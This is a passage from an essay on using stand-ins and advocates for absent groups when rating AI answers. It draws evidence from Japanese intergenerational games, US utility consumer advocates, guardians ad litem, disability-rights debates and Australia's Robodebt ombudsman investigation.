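People's own answers aren't always reliable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often make up an opinion on the spot, particularly about values. In its analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The company could show the same tenants some letters twice, a few weeks apart, and give less weight to answers that change for no apparent reason.

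An expert is still the better choice for questions of fact. Twenty tenants may all like a letter that gives them the wrong notice period, but a housing lawyer would spot the mistake. An expert may also be the only practical choice if the group is very hard to reach, or if the company has 10,000 pairs of letters and can't pay for 200,000 answers. The company could have the lawyer explain the legal consequences of each letter in a small sample, then ask 20 tenants which they would rather receive. Comparing their choices with hers would also show how far to trust her on the remaining pairs.

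### When nobody can supply the right answer

All of these tests need someone's answer to compare with the prediction. Even in medicine that answer is imperfect, because nobody can find out what an unconscious patient wants at the time. The studies behind the 68% figure asked people, while they could still answer, what they would want in an imagined future. A patient who would refuse a breathing machine today might feel differently once he needed one.

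Researchers can't make even this compromise for people not yet born. A company could save its stand-in's predictions and check them with people in 2060, but the model would be long out of use by then. Those people might also approve of earlier decisions partly because they grew up with the results. The company could instead have the stand-in predict what today's 20-year-olds think of decisions that governments made before they were born. A bad score would be a warning. Even if she scored well, showing some skill at a similar task, nobody could check whether that skill carried over to people born in 2060.

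The lack of an accuracy score matters less if the stand-in never claimed to predict anyone's wishes. Under the best-interests standard, she should seek what is good for the absent party, even if that party would disagree. For example, a trustee who would have a two-year-old walked back to bed may be right about what is good for the child, even though the child wants to stay up.

*Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of medical stand-ins, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients, and five said they wouldn't use software that predicted the patient's wishes because they went by the patient's best interests. Some of the wrong answers in the accuracy studies may therefore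 have come from stand-ins who chose what they thought was good for the patient, even though the researchers had asked them to predict what the patient would want.

A trustee who relies on best interests needs other evidence that she is right. If she represents toddlers, for example, she can use research on their sleep. For people not yet born, she can point to common needs such as clean water, but she can say much less about their tastes. A trustee for tenants who keeps wrongly predicting what they want can't defend herself by appealing to their best interests, because they are adults and may have good reasons for preferring a letter she thinks is bad for them.

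## Does an advocate in the room change what a group decides?

A company needs to know how much advocates influence the people who decide, as well as how often they are right. Even an advocate who understands tenants perfectly can't help them if nobody listens, and a persuasive advocate who misunderstands them can do harm. The evidence on advocates' influence comes from outside AI, mainly from bargaining games in Japan and hearings about electricity prices in the United States.

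### Speaking for the next group

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, had 180 Japanese students choose between money for themselves and money for the students who came after them. Groups of three had ten minutes to agree on whether to take 3,600 or 2,700 yen and how to split it. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for every later group in their chain, while taking the smaller sum left the next group with the same choice. A chain of five groups earns 9,000 yen in total if every group takes the larger sum (3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing), and 13,500 yen if every group takes the smaller one.

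In seven of the 12 chains, one student in each group drew a card that made her the negotiator for later groups, and she had to tell the other two. The instructions didn't mention generations or the environment. The negotiator was still paid from what her own group took, so she stood to lose money by succeeding. Of the 35 groups with a negotiator, 21 (60%) chose the sustainable option, compared with seven of the 25 without one (28%).

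These 60 decisions weren't independent, because each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The groups in each chain chose the sustainable option an average of 3.0 times out of five with negotiators and 1.4 times without. Shuffling the 12 chains at random between the two conditions would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. The effect is probably real, but 12 chains are too few to estimate its size precisely. Kamijo and colleagues also acknowledge that students taking instructions from professors may have done what they thought the professors wanted.

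The negotiator took part in the decision as well as advocating, but her own vote can't explain the result. Every group without a negotiator ended up unanimous, so changing one member's mind would still have left a two-to-one majority for the same option. She must have influenced the other members, 54% of whom finished in favor of the sustainable option, compared with 28% of students in groups without a negotiator.

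In recordings of the discussions, arguments for the larger sum made up 28% of statements in groups without a negotiator. In groups with one, they made up only 18% of the other two members' statements, while the share of arguments for the sustainable option rose only from 14% to 17%. The negotiator seems to have done more to discourage selfish arguments than to spread unselfish ones.

The negotiator helped more in groups where at least one of the three members did not score as generous on a questionnaire. Of these groups, 13 of 21 chose the sustainable option with a negotiator, and none of nine did without one. When all three members scored as generous, groups chose it about equally often with a negotiator (8 of 14) and without (7 of 16). But students filled in the questionnaire after the discussion, which may have affected their answers.

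Not all the negotiators were loyal. Of the 33 whose final opinion was clear, ten favored the larger sum. A company that paid its advocate for infants partly in shares might have the same problem.

### Towns, surveys and weaker results

Supporters of this approach, known as Future Design, soon took it to Japanese towns. In Yahaba, in northern Japan, researchers asked some residents to act as a future generation and others to speak for the present, and had them work out a plan for the town together. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) presents such a municipal exercise as a first attempt.

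Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, review later exercises that, unlike the laboratory game, involved real policies. In one town, people acting as future residents produced markedly different plans for the water system in 2050. In a large survey, taking the future residents' side made people more willing to accept higher water charges. But participants gave up nothing by endorsing a plan or ticking a box on a survey.

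Results elsewhere have been mixed. In Bangladesh, according to Kuo and colleagues, having someone represent future generations had an effect in rural areas but very little in cities. In another study, imagining the future didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. Kuo and colleagues suggest this was because nobody told participants to act as representatives. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after the fact, and people may just be more reluctant to give away their own money.

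Kuo and colleagues' own experiment is closer to how AI raters work, because its 950 participants in Taiwan took part alone and online. About half imagined traveling to 2050 by time machine, wrote down what they saw, and then read that they were now representatives of future generations. Everyone then compared carbon taxes with a policy of no carbon tax. The imagined trip raised support for the taxes by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the tax. Participants received the same shopping voucher whatever they chose, so the experiment measured stated support rather than willingness to pay.

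Other experiments also found effects without an advocate present. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), Shahen, Kotani and Saijo had people play a version of the game alone. Kuo and colleagues report that those who first put themselves in the next generation's place were 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. *When money is not enough* (2026) found, in two experiments with more than 2,200 people in total, that simply knowing a future generation would be affected changed what people chose.

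Such reminders don't work on everyone. In the survey behind *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, half the participants learned how many descendants they might have over the next 250 years and divided resources between generations before judging climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present with people in the future* (2024) reports that this raised support for the policies among women and non-binary people but had no effect on men. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference, so the finding needs to be replicated.

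Whom people are reminded of also matters. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes a version of the game in which researchers first sorted people by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players were more likely to choose the sustainable option when it would benefit future members of their own group. A second experiment, with Japan and China as the groups, had a similar result. If even a preference in paintings can make a difference, raters who own their homes may not respond much to a reminder about tenants, and perhaps even less to one about hens.

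### Advocates in electricity hearings

Courts appoint advocates for children, and Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations. Advocates in electricity hearings are easier to study than either, because the hearings produce a number that researchers can compare. In the United States, a state commission decides how much profit a private electricity company may earn on its shareholders' investment, and what it may charge homes and businesses. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates to take part in these hearings. An advocate can examine the company's filings, call witnesses and appeal to the courts, but has no vote. City Energy Project (2022), which also counted nonprofit advocates and attorneys general, found only five states without an advocate.

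In 2006, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for a return of 11.0%. A consumer group, the Citizens Utility Board, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for much less. The commission didn't adopt the expert's figure, but it allowed only 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

One case can't show what the commission would have done without the advocate. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, therefore analyzed all 1,349 major reviews of electricity companies' rates between 1980 and 2007. Allowed returns averaged 13.5%, and were about 0.45 percentage points lower where there was an advocate. For the average company in 2007, that difference meant $7.9 million (3.7%) less in annual operating income, which would save a household about $6 a year.

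Advocates also seem to have affected companies before any hearing began. A company was 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year if its state had an advocate. Companies start most reviews themselves, to ask for higher rates, so they were probably putting off requests they expected an advocate to fight.

Households gained more at the expense of other customers. In states with advocates, household rates were lower relative to business rates, a difference worth about $42 a year to the average household. Most advocates have a duty to represent all customers, so they may have favored some of the people they represent over others. But the estimate depends on three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007, and Fremeth and colleagues advise caution about it.

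States that create advocates also differ from states that don't. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) found that states were more likely to create one when fuel costs had risen sharply and when Democrats held power but weren't confident of keeping it. Such states might have been tougher on electricity companies anyway. Fremeth and colleagues account for permanent differences between states by comparing each state with itself before and after it created an advocate. However, 16 states already had advocates when the data began in 1980, so they can't be compared in this way. Of the 17 that created one later, 13 had done so by 1984. For those 13, the data cover at most four years before the change, when interest rates were unusually high and unstable.

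To account for differences between states that change over time, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have a consumer advocate. This raised the estimated effect on returns to 0.83 points. The method assumes that whatever leads a state to have an ombudsman doesn't also make its commission tougher on companies. That assumption is doubtful if the cause is public sympathy for consumers. An earlier study that Holburn and Vanden Bergh cite estimated the effect at 0.19 to 0.37 points. All the estimates are in the same direction, but the largest is more than four times the smallest.

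None of this proves that the advocates were right. A lower return saves customers money now but could discourage a company from maintaining its power lines, and Fremeth and colleagues didn't examine whether service suffered.

### What would reach a rater working alone?

Advocates might change decisions by supplying information, reminding people of someone they had forgotten, making selfishness embarrassing, or threatening to appeal. These influences would not all affect a rater at a screen equally.

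The information an advocate provides should carry over best to a written brief, because a rater can read it. New information can't explain the result of the Japanese game, in which every student had seen all the payoffs, but it clearly mattered in Illinois. Raters often know less than the students in the game did, so a brief could tell them something new.

A reminder can also appear on a screen, and the experiment in Taiwan suggests that it can work on people who are alone. We don't know whether it would still work on the five-hundredth pair of letters, because participants in these experiments made at most a few dozen choices. A reminder may also make raters care more about tenants without helping them understand what tenants want. Eyal and colleagues found that people who imagined another person's point of view were no better at predicting that person's answers.

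Most of the social pressure would disappear with a brief, because a rater can ignore it without anyone knowing. A student who wanted the larger sum had to say so in front of someone speaking for those who would lose by it. Raters may still feel some pressure from imagining how others would judge them. Among people in Taiwan who had imagined 2050, those who expected others to condemn them for doing nothing about carbon were more likely to choose a tax. There was no clear link among people who hadn't imagined it.

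An advocate in AI training could not threaten to appeal unless the company created an appeals process. An American commission has to give reasons based on the evidence, and a court can overturn its decision if it ignores the advocate's case. Fremeth and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in Britain, where consumer advocates have money and procedural rights but the regulator has less of a duty to answer them. A brief that raters may skip is closer to the British arrangement.

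### An experiment with raters

A company could test this directly by assigning raters at random to four conditions:

| Condition | What the rater gets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | The landlord's request and two letters | The starting point |
| Reminder | One added line saying that a tenant will receive the letter | Attention alone |
| Brief | A page from the tenants' advocate | Information and argument |
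| Brief with review | The same page; the rater must answer its main point, and the advocate can send ratings to a second rater | A duty to answer |

Separately, a random sample of tenants would rate the same letters. The advocate must write her briefs without seeing their answers, because an advocate for infants would never have such answers. For some pairs, a second writer should argue just as carefully for the other letter, to test whether raters can resist a persuasive advocate who is wrong. The company should tell the raters about this afterward and keep those ratings out of training.

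For each pair, let t be the share of tenants who prefer letter B, p₀ the share of ordinary raters who do, and p₁ the share of raters who do after reading the brief. The brief's influence is p₁ − p₀. Whether it helped is a separate calculation:

improvement = (p₀ − t)² − (p₁ − t)²

Suppose a brief raises raters' support for letter B from 20% to 35%. If 70% of tenants prefer B, the squared gap between raters and tenants falls from 0.25 to 0.1225, an improvement of about 0.13. If only 10% of tenants prefer B, the squared gap grows from 0.01 to 0.0625, an improvement of about −0.05. The brief shifts raters by the same amount in both cases, but in the second it moves them away from the tenants' view. The company should average the improvement over many pairs. About 20 tenants per pair are enough, because chance error in their share adds the same amount to both squared gaps on average and cancels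 out when one is subtracted from the other.

The experiment needn't be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 290 raters in each condition if each rated one pair. If each rated 20 pairs, and the correlation between one rater's answers was 0.1, about 43 per condition would be enough. It would be worth paying for more raters to find out whether briefs work better for some kinds of letter than others.

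Raters who had seen briefs should also rate some pairs without a brief. If they still considered the tenant, a company could write briefs for a small fraction of its comparisons and get some benefit in the rest. The company could then train a separate reward model on each condition's ratings and test each model on new letters, to check that it had learned to favor what tenants want rather than, say, longer letters.

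There would be no t to measure for infants, so the company would have to rely partly on what it learned from tenants, especially how raters responded to briefs written for the wrong letter. If raters followed those briefs as readily as the advocate's own, the company would have little reason to expect them to catch mistakes by an advocate for infants.

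## What do guardians ad litem show?

When a court decides where a neglected child should live, the arguments before the judge come mostly from the state and the child's parents. A guardian ad litem (Latin for "for the lawsuit") is someone the court appoints to represent the child in that one case. Courts also appoint guardians ad litem for adults who can't manage a lawsuit themselves, and for people not yet born. The guardian doesn't raise the child. She acts as an advocate, leaving the decision to the judge, but like a trustee she uses her own judgment about what is good for the child.

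Federal law in the United States has required states to provide a guardian ad litem in child abuse and neglect cases since 1974. The guardian may be a lawyer or a trained volunteer called a Court Appointed Special Advocate (CASA). *The Guardian ad Litem in Dependency Proceedings* (Bruce and Tyner, 2022) describes how the job works in Georgia, where more than 2,700 volunteers serve over half of the children in these cases. Bruce ran the state's child advocate office and Tyner worked for Georgia CASA, so they know the rules well and believe in the role.

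### How a case runs

Suppose a social worker finds a six-year-old boy alone in an apartment twice in one week, and the state asks a Georgia court to put him in foster care. The court must appoint a guardian ad litem for him, preferably before the first hearing. The guardian needs approved training and can't be a party to the case.

The appointment order lets her read records that are normally confidential. She must interview the boy before each hearing in a way that suits his age, talk to his doctors and other professionals, and form her own view of the facts. Georgia law gives her 13 factors to consider, including his physical safety, his attachments, his wishes and the risks of foster care itself. She writes reports for the court and all the parties, and she may not discuss the case privately with the judge.

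At the hearing, the guardian listens to the evidence and makes a recommendation, which she should change if the evidence warrants it. A volunteer can't call witnesses or object to evidence, because only lawyers may do that. The parents' lawyer can cross-examine her about the facts behind her recommendation. The judge must hear the recommendation but can reject it, and the state must still prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the child needs protection.

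After the judge issues an order, the guardian checks whether the parents and the state are following it, and she can ask for another hearing. Her job ends when the judge releases her, usually once the child has a permanent home. Any party can ask the judge to remove her sooner, but the law often protects guardians from lawsuits.

A guardian can follow this procedure and still give bad advice. In *In re B.R.J.*, a Georgia case from 2018, the state had taken children into care because of their parents' drug use and later asked the court to end the mother's parental rights. The guardian supported the request, and the judge granted it. The guardian had seen the mother encourage the children to run around an office during a visit and get upset when discussing losing them for good. She also worried about how the mother, with her temper, would handle "rambunctious" children.

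The mother appealed and won. By the time of the hearing she had adequate housing, a stable income and clean drug tests, and she had finished a treatment program. Bruce and Tyner review the legal factors and find that the guardian had identified no specific danger to the children. The guardian's training and the list of factors hadn't stopped her from relying on a few impressions. The appeals court could correct the result because the mother had a strong reason to fight it and a right to appeal.

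### When the child disagrees

A child may want to go home when the guardian thinks home is unsafe, so Georgia also gives the child a lawyer, who argues for what the child wants. One person can do both jobs until the two roles conflict, but Bruce and Tyner advise against it because the duties differ so much.

| | Guardian ad litem | Child's own lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for | What she thinks is best, after considering the child's wishes | What the child says he wants |
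| What the child tells her | She may have to report it to the court | She keeps it secret unless he agrees |
| Cross-examination | The parties can question her about her report | The parties can't question her |
| If the client is a baby | She can still make a recommendation | She has no stated wishes to follow |

A child's lawyer and guardian ad litem came into open conflict in a case from Walton County, Georgia. A court had found the child "deprived," the legal term at the time, and the lawyer appealed. The guardian, who thought the child was getting much-needed treatment in state care, filed a brief opposing the appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia dismissed the appeal in *In the Interest of W. L. H* (2012), and the state's Supreme Court agreed. Justice Melton (2013) wrote in *In the Interest of W.L.H., a child* that a child could appeal such a ruling only through a guardian ad litem.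 In a passage that Youth Today (2013) quotes, he wrote that letting a child override decisions about his own best interests would be "inappropriate, indeed unwise."

This has some merit, since a frightened or very young child may ask to go back to a dangerous parent. But the ruling also let the guardian decide whether a higher court would review a judgment she agreed with. She could have argued against the appeal without having the power to block it, which is what Bruce and Tyner now advise guardians to do. Georgia has since made children parties to their own cases, and it is unclear whether the court would rule the same way today.

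Washington State's *Guardian ad litem* statute requires the guardian to report to the court both what the child has said he wants and her own findings on his best interests. AI training could easily copy this rule. A stand-in for 14-year-olds could record which answer the teenagers preferred alongside the one she chose. The company would then see how often she overruled them, which it couldn't tell from her vote alone.

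### The objection from disability rights

Guardians for adults face a more basic objection. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity, meaning the power to hold rights and make legally binding decisions, on an equal basis with everyone else. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concluded in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that governments must abolish "substitute decision-making," including guardianship, and that offering an alternative while keeping guardians isn't enough.

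The alternative is supported decision-making. A man with an intellectual disability might choose a friend to explain his options and help others understand his answers, and he could dismiss the friend at any time. If nobody can work out what he wants even after significant efforts, the committee says others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of his best interests. This is close to substituted judgment, although the committee opposes substitute decision-making.

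The committee originally defined substitute decision-making by three features: the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. A *Corrigendum* (2018) changed the "and" joining these features to "or." Read literally, the new definition covers a guardian who does exactly what the person wants, if a court could have appointed her over the person's objection.

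Critics think this goes too far. *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, a review of the law in the United Kingdom and Ireland, reports that Szmukler calls the committee's position "absolutist" and that Dawson argues the convention's rights can conflict with each other. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* notes that some other UN human rights bodies also disagree with abolition. Canada accepted Article 12 with a reservation meant to protect its existing system. In 2025, the committee was still criticizing countries for keeping guardianship, including Finland (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

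The hardest case for the committee is someone in a coma who left no instructions. Somebody else has to decide on his treatment, and the decision isn't his even if it is called an interpretation of his will. Skowron warns against treating the "best" interpretation of a person's will as the true one. The committee's objection is much stronger when the person can communicate but others find the communication slow or difficult. Stavert (2021), in *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts*, describes a continuing debate over whether equal rights require abolishing all substitutes or could allow some to remain.

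This does not rule out a stand-in for toddlers, because the committee accepts that children's best interests should be a primary consideration. A company also does not remove anyone's legal capacity by hiring a trustee to rate answers for adults with intellectual disabilities. But the committee's reasoning suggests that the company should first help those adults rate the answers themselves, for example with simpler wording, more time, or a helper they choose.

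### Do children with an advocate fare better?

Researchers usually measure whether a child leaves foster care for a permanent home with parents, relatives or an adoptive family. In *The effect of CASA on child welfare permanency outcomes*, a study of 31,754 foster children in Texas, children with a CASA volunteer had lower odds of leaving for a permanent home. They were less likely to return to their parents. Among children who didn't return, those with a volunteer were more likely to be adopted, but among children who were neither returned nor adopted, those with a volunteer were less likely to get a relative as a permanent guardian. NCCPR, a campaign group hostile to CASA, adds in its post *#CASAsoWhite* (2019) that more of the children with volunteers reached adulthood without a permanent home, and that a state CASA program paid for the research.

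LaValle, the head of Dallas CASA, replied that the differences were small and that volunteers don't decide how cases end. The second point is true, but if volunteers have no influence over outcomes, they can't improve them.

A better reason for doubt is that judges may assign advocates to the children with the hardest cases. Imagine that 90% of 1,000 easy cases and 60% of 1,000 hard ones end in a permanent home, and that advocates make no difference to either kind. If judges assign advocates to 20% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, then 67.5% of the children with advocates find permanent homes, compared with 80% of those without. The advocates appear to do harm only because a larger share of their cases were hard.

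The Texas researchers corrected for this by weighting. An easy case with an advocate had a one-in-five chance of getting one, so it counts five times, while a hard case with an advocate counts 1.67 times. After similar weighting of the children without advocates, both groups in the example come out at 75%. But this works only if the records show which cases are hard. If a judge appoints an advocate because a father seemed menacing in court, that reason may not be in the database. *Who Gets a CASA?* (Osborne, Lawson and Manrique-Betanzos, 2018) examines how Texas judges made these appointments. Its findings should have helped with the correction, but they can't make up for missing records.

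Permanency is also an imperfect measure of a child's welfare. An advocate who keeps a child from going home to a violent parent is doing her job, but may score lower on permanency as a result. The Texas result is therefore a warning about CASA, but it doesn't prove that volunteers hurt children. Other research is inconclusive. OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, found only one study that directly compared volunteers with lawyers. Nearly all the studies that looked at adoption found that children with volunteers were adopted more often, but other results were mixed.

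A randomized trial avoids the selection problem. Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues followed 264 lawyers who represented 4,274 children in Georgia and Washington State (*Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children*, 2016). About half the lawyers, chosen at random, got two days of training, then regular coaching and group meetings for about two and a half years. Local courts kept assigning children by rotation. Every child in the trial had a lawyer at some point, so the trial tested the training, not whether having a lawyer helps.

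The table gives hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.40 means that, among children still in care, those with trained lawyers left for permanent homes at a 40% higher rate. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the training had no effect.

| Time since entering care | Washington | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| First three years | 1.16 (p = 0.30) | 1.17 (p = 0.20) |
| First six months | 1.40 (p = 0.03) | 1.20 (p = 0.20) |
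| Six months to three years | 1.02 (p = 0.89) | 1.15 (p = 0.28) |

Orlebeke and colleagues emphasize the Washington result for the first six months and suggest reasons for it. Washington's lawyers attended more of the coaching, had older clients, and argued for what the children wanted, whereas many of Georgia's lawyers argued for the children's best interests. But the two states' six-month ratios, 1.40 and 1.20, are too uncertain to tell apart. A gap that large would arise by chance nearly half the time if the true ratios were equal. Combining the states gives a ratio of roughly 1.17 over three years, with a p-value of about 0.10. The training may have helped a little, but the trial was too small to be sure, and about half the children were still in care when it ended.

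In Georgia, trained lawyers reported meeting the children more often and spending more time on their cases, but their clients' outcomes weren't clearly better. QIC-ChildRep, the project that designed the training, also found no measurable improvement in how well lawyers argued for the children's wishes. An AI company that trained its stand-ins and then counted the hours they worked could easily mistake their effort for a benefit to the people they represent.

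Washington State Courts compared counties in a pilot program that gave children trained lawyers with two similar counties outside it, and reported signs of shorter cases and less disruption. Based on early results, the state legislature voted in 2021 to extend the program to every county over six years. The comparison wasn't randomized, so differences between the counties could explain some of the improvement.

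### Guardians for people not yet born

Trust law has the closest legal equivalent to a stand-in for future people. A trust holds property for its beneficiaries, who may include grandchildren not yet born. In *Hatch v. Riggs National Bank* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1968), a woman wanted to change a trust she had set up, and the change required the consent of every beneficiary. Some beneficiaries were her future heirs, and nobody could know who they were until she died. An appeal court had already suggested appointing a guardian ad litem to represent them.

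Such a guardian can have a lot of power. An Illinois General Assembly law lets the guardian "represent the interests of, bind, and approve" agreements for unborn beneficiaries, so a child could be born already bound by an agreement that a stranger approved for her. The Iowa Legislature's *Appointment of guardian ad litem* lets the guardian consider "general family benefit" when approving a settlement under a court's supervision. The guardian could presumably accept a little less money for the unborn to end a family feud. Both states let one guardian represent several people only if their interests don't conflict.

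A case in Jersey shows that these representatives can influence a court's decision. A trustee wanted to move money out of four family trusts into a new one, which would pay any claims by a beneficiary's future spouse if they divorced. All the adult beneficiaries agreed. The representative for the minors and the unborn joined the case late and argued, among other things, that the plan wasn't in their interests. The court shared these concerns and refused to approve the plan (Swinhoe-Standen, 2024, *Five things to remember when acting for minors and unborn children*). Courts seldom refuse such requests, according to *Obtaining a blessing from the Court* (Alexander, Hooper and Garnier). The judges might have spotted the problems unaided, but none of the adult beneficiaries was objecting.

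Swinhoe-Standen advises lawyers for the unborn to make a sensible decision on the facts available rather than model ever more possible futures, and to control their fees, since a court may see a large bill as a warning sign. This advice is reasonable for dividing a family's money, because the representative knows whose descendants she speaks for and can assume that they would rather have more money than less. Someone speaking for everyone born after 2060 can assume much less about what they would want from a chatbot. Bankruptcy courts come somewhat closer to this situation when they appoint representatives for people whom a company's products may make ill years later.

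### What carries over to AI training

A guardian ad litem usually represents one child, in a case with a file, a judge and an opponent. A stand-in for toddlers would represent millions of children she has never met, through thousands of small choices between AI answers. Spending an hour investigating each of 10,000 comparisons would take her about five years of full-time work. She would also have no one like the mother in *B.R.J.* to challenge her, because a father who gets bad advice about bedtime won't know that a stand-in's rating helped to produce it.

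The procedure would work better for kinds of questions than for single ratings. The company could have the stand-in investigate bedtime advice once, using research on children's sleep and interviews with parents and pediatricians. She would write a report that covered a fixed list of factors and included the evidence against her view. Somebody arguing for tired parents would then cross-examine her, and a third person would decide what raters or the constitution should say. A hundred hours of this work could affect far more answers than a hundred hours of rating.

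The judge is the hardest part to copy. A judge doesn't work for either side, whereas a company that settles these arguments itself is judging a case about its own product. An outside panel would be more independent, but only if the company couldn't ignore the panel or replace members whose decisions it disliked.

Companies should also copy the rule about conflicts of interest. Hiring one stand-in for everyone who can't rate answers would be cheaper, but their interests can clash, and one person could not argue wholeheartedly for both sides. For example, if a parent asks for cheap sources of protein for a toddler, eggs may benefit the toddler, but the hens may suffer.

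A company can test the effect of stand-ins more easily than courts can test the effect of guardians ad litem. It can choose at random which kinds of question a stand-in investigates first, then compare the answers on both sets before extending the investigations to the rest. A judge might reasonably refuse to decide by lottery which abused children get an advocate, so researchers have had to use years of selective appointments and try to separate the effect of the advocate from the effect of how cases were selected.

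## What do ombudsmen show?

An ombudsman is a public official who investigates complaints that a government office has treated someone badly, for example by losing a disabled man's application and then ignoring his letters. Unlike a guardian ad litem, who takes one child's side before a judge decides, she is impartial and usually gets involved after the decision. If she agrees with the complaint, she tells the office how to put things right, but she can rarely order it to do so.

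An ombudsman is neither a trustee nor an advocate, because she may conclude that the office she investigates did nothing wrong. She is useful to an absent party because she can demand records that a parent or a charity would never see. More than 140 countries have ombudsmen of some kind. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, lists the protections she needs from the government she investigates in its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019).

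Parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by more than a simple majority, after an open competition. Her term should be longer than that of whoever appointed her. Ideally, she serves a single term of at least seven years, so that she doesn't have to worry about reappointment. Parliament or a court may remove her only for incapacity or misconduct, and nobody may give her instructions. The government may not cut her budget during the year unless it also cuts the budgets of other state institutions. Auditors may check whether she spent the money legally, but not whether she chose the right cases.

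Anyone, including an organization, may complain to an ombudsman free of charge, and she may also open an inquiry when nobody has complained. The Venice Commission wants her to have an enforceable right to every relevant document, even confidential legal advice. She can require officials to reply to her recommendations by a deadline, but the Commission's principles don't give her the power to make them comply.

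### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a program, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly hidden their earnings. It took a person's income for a whole year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 two-week periods. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 in each of 13 periods and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefits. Her average was A$1,000, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 every time she claimed. Unless she could find her old payslips, the department could demand repayment based on income she didn't have in those weeks.

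Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could ask employers for records. The department expected to check about 783,000 cases in 2016–17 and left recipients to find the evidence. Many people complained, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office opened an investigation on its own initiative on January 10, 2017.

Glenn (2017), then acting Ombudsman, reported the results that April in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. But this standard misses the main fault, which is that averaging gives the wrong answer for the casual worker even when it is calculated correctly from the tax records. An AI developer could similarly defend a chatbot by pointing out that its answers score well with raters who didn't know a baby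 was involved.

Glenn made eight recommendations, mostly about clearer letters, better staff training and more help for vulnerable people. The department accepted all of them, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) later reported significant progress. Some of the changes were useful. For example, the department added the phone number of the team that handled these cases, which the first letters had left out, and stopped automatically charging a 10% fee to people who responded. But the scheme was unlawful, and the improvements helped it to continue. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission that examined the scheme in 2023 found that Glenn's report had given it "a veneer of legitimacy." Counting accepted recommendations is a poor way to judge an ombudsman, because an agency will readily accept the ones that leave its main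 policy alone.

### What the departments held back

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy behind the scheme. It had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces the emails showing what happened to this advice.

On February 19, 2017, the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. Two lawyers at Social Services thought the request covered the 2014 advice. The department sent only newer advice, obtained two weeks after the investigation began, that allowed averaging as a last resort. Investigators noticed the omission because Human Services had given them a 2015 briefing for ministers, which mentioned that Social Services thought the plan needed a change in the law. They asked again and received the 2014 advice, along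 with an explanation that the plan had changed since then. The Royal Commission later found that explanation to be false.

Meanwhile, the office had sent Human Services an outline of its report. One official told colleagues this was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report," because investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another official hoped to remove problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. In the published report, Glenn thanked the department for its cooperation.

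The office could have issued formal notices, with penalties for refusing to answer, but it made only requests, which carried no penalty, as the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* explains. It also never asked an outside lawyer whether averaging was legal, and the Royal Commission criticized Glenn for this. But the office had no legal right to search the departments' computer systems for missing documents, and it couldn't halt the scheme.

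Robodebt continued until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. Groves (2025) credits a class action in the Federal Court with ending the scheme. By then, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the government had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. It later promised to repay what it had wrongly taken.

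Australia has since strengthened the office. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* describes a law that took effect on February 15, 2025, and gives the Ombudsman more power to investigate departments. Under the bill behind it, officials had a duty to help, and investigators could look through records remotely. Civil Liberties Australia objected that the Ombudsman still couldn't settle a complaint if a department refused to reconsider. Punishment for misleading the office has been slow and mild. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled it in 2017, but the commission didn't refer her for prosecution, partly because a criminal court couldn't hear her key admissions.

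### The Dutch benefits affair

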